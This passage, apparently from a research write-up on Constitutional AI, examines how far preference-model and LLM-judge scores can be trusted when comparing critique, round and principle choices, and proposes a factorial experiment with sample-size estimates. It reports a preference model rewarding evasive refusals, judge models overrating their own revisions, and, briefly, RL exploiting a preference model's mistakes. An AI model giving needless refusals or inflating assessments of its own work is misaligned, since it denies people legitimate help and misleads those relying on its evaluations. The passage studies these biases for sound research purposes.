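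Clifford and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing 30 principles. Selecting those that performed best individually produced many near-duplicates, such as several versions of a preference for specific examples. Selecting those that corrected each other's mistakes produced a more varied list. On new data, majority votes were 65.9% accurate with the repetitive list and 65.8% accurate with the varied one, so accuracy could not show whether a list contained 30 different ideas or far fewer in different words. The harmlessness score in Bai and colleagues' ablation may have the same weakness. Nine of the 16 principles in that ablation are general instructions, so the pool contains fewer than 16 different ideas.

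## How far can the scores be trusted, and how could the three choices be tested together?

The scores are good enough to show that revision removes a lot of harm, but not to settle small differences between ways of revising. All the scores come from a preference model. Bai and colleagues asked people to compare only finished models, such as SL-CAI, and report no human test of models trained on different kinds of revision. Testing the three choices together would take several thousand human judgments and a factorial experiment, which combines every setting of one choice with every setting of the others.

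### High scores are the least reliable

Bai and colleagues warn that the PM is less well calibrated at high scores. This warning applies to the later rounds and probably to most revisions by the largest models.

Anthropic earlier attributed this problem to a shortage of high-scoring answers in the training comparisons. Crowdworkers continued each red-teaming conversation from the more harmful reply, so the data contain few thoughtful answers later in a conversation. The preference model therefore has little basis for ranking two such answers.

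The PM's error at high scores could make the benefit of the steady rise over four rounds look larger or smaller than it is. A score gain of 0.3 predicts that people will prefer the newer answer 57% of the time. The real figure is 54% if the PM doubles the true differences at high scores, and 65% if it halves them. In the comparisons of critiques and principles, real differences may also hardly show if nearly all of a large model's revisions score close to the highest values the PM gives.

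Inflated scores are less of a worry here than in reinforcement learning, where training rewards a model for exploiting the PM's mistakes. The revision pipeline never used the PM's scores, so the refiner could not learn from them what the PM overrates.

### A preference for evasive answers

Bai and colleagues also suspect that their combined helpful-and-harmless PM rewarded evasive answers, such as "I can't answer that". The crowdworkers who made its training comparisons had instructions only about harm. In the later human tests, crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two similarly harmless answers. Bai and colleagues think this change probably explains why the harmlessness gap between helpful-only models and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was much smaller than in Anthropic's previous tests.

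They warn only about the combined PM, but the warning probably applies at least as strongly to the harmlessness PM, because the preference for evasiveness comes from the harmlessness comparisons and the harmlessness PM had no helpfulness comparisons to counteract it. But Bai and colleagues found that the revisions were rarely evasive, which limits how much this preference could affect the results.

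Even a small bias in the PM could affect the results of the critique ablation. Suppose the PM gives flat refusals an extra 0.5 points, and critiques raise the share of flat refusals from 10% to 30%. The average score then rises by 0.1 without any reduction in harm. The table shows how the PM's flaws could affect each ablation.

| Choice | How the PM could create an effect | How the PM could hide an effect |
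| --- | --- | --- |
| Critique | Critiques lead to more flat refusals, which score higher | Critiques lead to fuller explanations, which the PM undervalues |
| Rounds | Each round makes the answer more evasive | Later rounds remove subtle harm that the PM can't detect at high scores |
| Principles | A small pool happens to favor principles that encourage refusals | Principles about tone lead to better answers that score no higher |

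Bai and colleagues had another measure that could have served as a check. In separate red-teaming sessions, crowdworkers rated from 0 to 4 how successful they had been at getting a model to say something harmful, and Anthropic trained a model to predict that rating. Bai and colleagues report the predicted ratings for models at different stages of reinforcement learning, but not for revisions. A flat refusal would still get the best possible rating, so evasiveness would have to be measured separately.

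### Two judges, one set of answers

Many recent studies use a language model as the judge instead of a PM. *Statutory AI* compared four rounds of the Constitutional AI method with a single round based on articles of the penal code, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge answers to 1,000 adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge labelled harmful, with GPT-5's figure first.

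| Model that wrote and revised | First answer | After four Constitutional AI rounds | After one Statutory AI round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 / 66.3 | 14.5 / 19.2 | 3.6 / 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 / 94.1 | 29.5 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 30.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3 / 66.0 | 14.9 / 19.2 | 5.0 / 6.8 |

Gemini was stricter than GPT-5 in all nine cases, by 1.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The judges agreed more closely on the statutory method's advantage over the other method, which was 7.7 to 10.9 points according to GPT-5 and 9.8 to 12.5 according to Gemini. Their scores therefore support the same ranking, but neither judge gives a dependable estimate of how many harmful answers remain.

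These averages can also hide disagreement about individual answers. After four Constitutional AI rounds, GPT-5 labeled 29.5% of Mistral's answers harmful and Gemini labeled 42.8% harmful. They must have disagreed on at least 13.3% of the answers, and could have disagreed on as many as 72.3%.

The judges also gave each revision a comparison score, meant to reflect serious loss of usefulness as well as harm. In every row of the results, this score equals 100% minus the share of harmful answers, so it adds no information about whether the revisions became less useful.

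Gemini judged its own answers in this study but showed no clear sign of favoring them. On average, it was stricter than GPT-5 by 4.8 points on its own answers, 4.9 on Qwen's and 11.8 on Mistral's.

### Do judges favor their own model's revisions?

Judges often favor answers from their own model, but researchers have studied this much more for ordinary answers than for revisions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. To separate favoritism from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

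All eight models ranked their own answers too high, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers carried no names, and adding names slightly reduced the bias, so the models were probably responding to style or reasoning.

Precise criteria don't stop judges from favoring their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested criteria that a program could check. Some judges were still over 50% more likely to pass an answer that failed a criterion when the answer was their own. The bias was worst when a judge compared two answers directly. A vote among five judges from different families reduced it but didn't eliminate it. On medical conversations, the bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, as "contains harmful content" does, than for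 criteria that describe a merit.

The direction of the bias varies. In one test in *RefusalBench* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet approved its own outputs at a rate 8.7 points lower than other models did, while Nova Pro approved its own at a rate 15.6 points higher. Differences in strictness can also affect scores more than any favoritism does, as they did in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026). Three research agents reviewed 117 of their own and each other's papers, and the strictest agent's average score was 2.8 points below the most lenient agent's.

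Evidence on scores for revisions is mixed. In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), models scored and revised their own translations over ten rounds. GPT-4's scores for translations from Yoruba started 8.1 points above a human rater's on a 25-point scale. After ten rounds they were 14.6 points above, although the rater found no measurable improvement. The pipeline kept a revision only if the model's own score for it had risen, so it tended to select revisions that the model overrated. The pipeline in *Constitutional AI* avoids that selection because it always keeps the latest revision.

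In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no sign that models are more likely to reject corrections to their own drafts. They gave four models corrections that a program had confirmed as improvements. Models rejected 15.3% of the corrections to their own drafts, while models from other families rejected 20.4% of the same corrections. With 85 drafts, the study could have missed a difference of up to about 13 percentage points. It also covered simple faults, such as a missing keyword.

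Judges can also underrate revision. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), a study of question answering, human labelers rated revisions slightly more favorably than the main judge did. A second judge confirmed only some of the gains the main judge found from a policy that chose when to revise. With GPT-OSS-20B as the writer, three gains were statistically significant under the main judge but only one under the second.

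In an ablation, one model usually writes every version. If a judge gives all of that model's answers the same bonus, the bonus cancels out when the versions are compared, but a bonus that grows with each round does not. Wu and colleagues found that repeated rewriting moves text towards a version the model no longer changes, and a judge from the same model family may score that version highly for the same reasons.

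Length could have a similar effect. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. An answer that grew by 19% in each of four rounds would double in length, so a judge might prefer it even if it were no safer. Reward models, which include PMs, have similar weaknesses. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), even a strong reward model was highly susceptible to several of the biases tested.

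An experimenter should therefore choose judges from model families other than the refiner's, report each judge's scores separately, and check whether the results hold among answers of similar length.

### Why changing one thing at a time isn't enough

The three choices overlap in *Constitutional AI*. Each extra round also uses a newly drawn principle, a critique also adds computation and sometimes guidance, and the size of the pool of principles matters mainly over several rounds.

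*Statutory AI* changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them explains its advantage over the Constitutional AI version. Its method used fewer rounds and hand-picked articles and left out the worked examples that the Constitutional AI version used, and its revision instruction explicitly ruled out harmful content in fictional contexts.

Changing one choice at a time avoids that problem but can miss interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. The scores below are invented.

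| | One round | Four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct revision | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Critiqued revision | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Suppose a developer starts from four critiqued rounds and tests each change separately. Dropping the critiques costs nothing, and cutting the rounds to one costs 0.3. The developer might expect both changes together to cost 0.3, but they cost 0.6, because critiques are useful when there is only one round. The interaction is the benefit of critiques over four rounds minus their benefit in one round:

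(2.2 − 2.2) − (1.9 − 1.6) = −0.3

The text of *Constitutional AI* discusses each choice separately and doesn't estimate any interactions.

### An experiment with 18 cells

A factorial experiment could combine two kinds of revision (direct and critiqued), three numbers of rounds (1, 2 and 4) and three pool sizes (1, 4 and 16), giving 18 combinations, or cells. The table shows how generation calls and the average number of different principles per prompt change with the number of rounds.

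| Rounds | Calls, direct | Calls, critiqued | Principles, pool of 1 | Principles, pool of 4 | Principles, pool of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 2.73 | 3.64 |

To keep the results for smaller pools from depending on which principles are chosen, the experimenter could divide the 16 principles into four pools of four, and separately into 16 pools of one, then give each pool an equal random share of the prompts. Every principle would then come up about equally often at every pool size. After one round, average harmlessness should be the same for pools of 1, 4 and 16, so any gap gives an idea of the random variation. A larger gap after four rounds would suggest that changing principles between rounds has an effect.

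The experiment also needs a direct version that uses as much computation as the critiqued one. In each round, the refiner could write two direct revisions, and a separate model could choose between them. Four direct rounds would then match four critiqued rounds in both the number of calls (nine) and the number of principles drawn. The experimenter should count tokens as well as calls.

All the cells can share a first answer, and the results for one and two rounds are intermediate steps of the four-round runs. Each prompt therefore needs 37 calls for the 18 cells: one first answer, 12 direct revisions, and 12 critiques with their 12 revisions. The compute-matched version adds 24 calls, for a total of 61. With 3,200 prompts, that is about 195,000 generated texts, about 12% of the number Bai and colleagues generated for their red-team prompts.

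The experiment would measure four things separately:

- **Harmlessness:** people choose the less harmful of two answers, ignoring how evasive either one is.
- **Helpfulness:** people choose the answer that offers more safe help. The prompts should include some ordinary requests, because revision can spoil answers that had nothing wrong with them.
- **Evasiveness:** the share of answers that neither explain an objection nor offer a safe alternative.
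- **Diversity:** the effective number of kinds of answer per prompt, from repeated runs on a smaller set of prompts.

Measuring harm and evasion separately would show whether a rise in the PM score reflects less harm or just more evasion. The experimenter should also choose the main comparisons in advance, because 18 cells form 153 possible pairs, and about eight of those would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none of the choices had any effect.

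### How many judgments would it take?

Suppose people compare a critiqued revision with a direct one, and p is the true probability that they prefer the critiqued version. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the preference, the number of judgments needed is approximately

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

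With p = 0.525, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.42)², or 1.96, and the denominator is 0.025², or 0.000625, which gives about 3,100 judgments. Halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number needed.

| True preference | Equivalent PM score difference | Judgments needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 3,100 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 190 |
| 65% | 0.6 | 85 |

In a similar calculation, Ansari and colleagues found that their study needed 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power. That would be far too few to detect the small differences expected between critiqued and direct revisions by a large model.

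The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, so each should come from a different prompt. In a factorial design, the critique comparison can use judgments from all nine combinations of rounds and pool size, so about 350 in each would be enough to estimate the average effect of critiques. Testing rounds and pool size just as precisely would bring the total to about 9,400, slightly more than the 8,135 harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected.

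Interactions take more judgments to detect than main effects. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points between the benefit of critiques in one round and in four would take about 6,300 judgments at each number of rounds, or 12,600 in all. A sensible compromise would be to use human judgments to measure the main effects and to check the PM and the model judges, then use the automatic scores to look for interactions.

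Experimenters can collect millions of automatic judgments, which reduces random error but not bias. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favored their own model family by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a third marked its own family down by 2.8. A bias of that size could create or cancel a 2.5-point effect if it affected critiqued and direct revisions differently.
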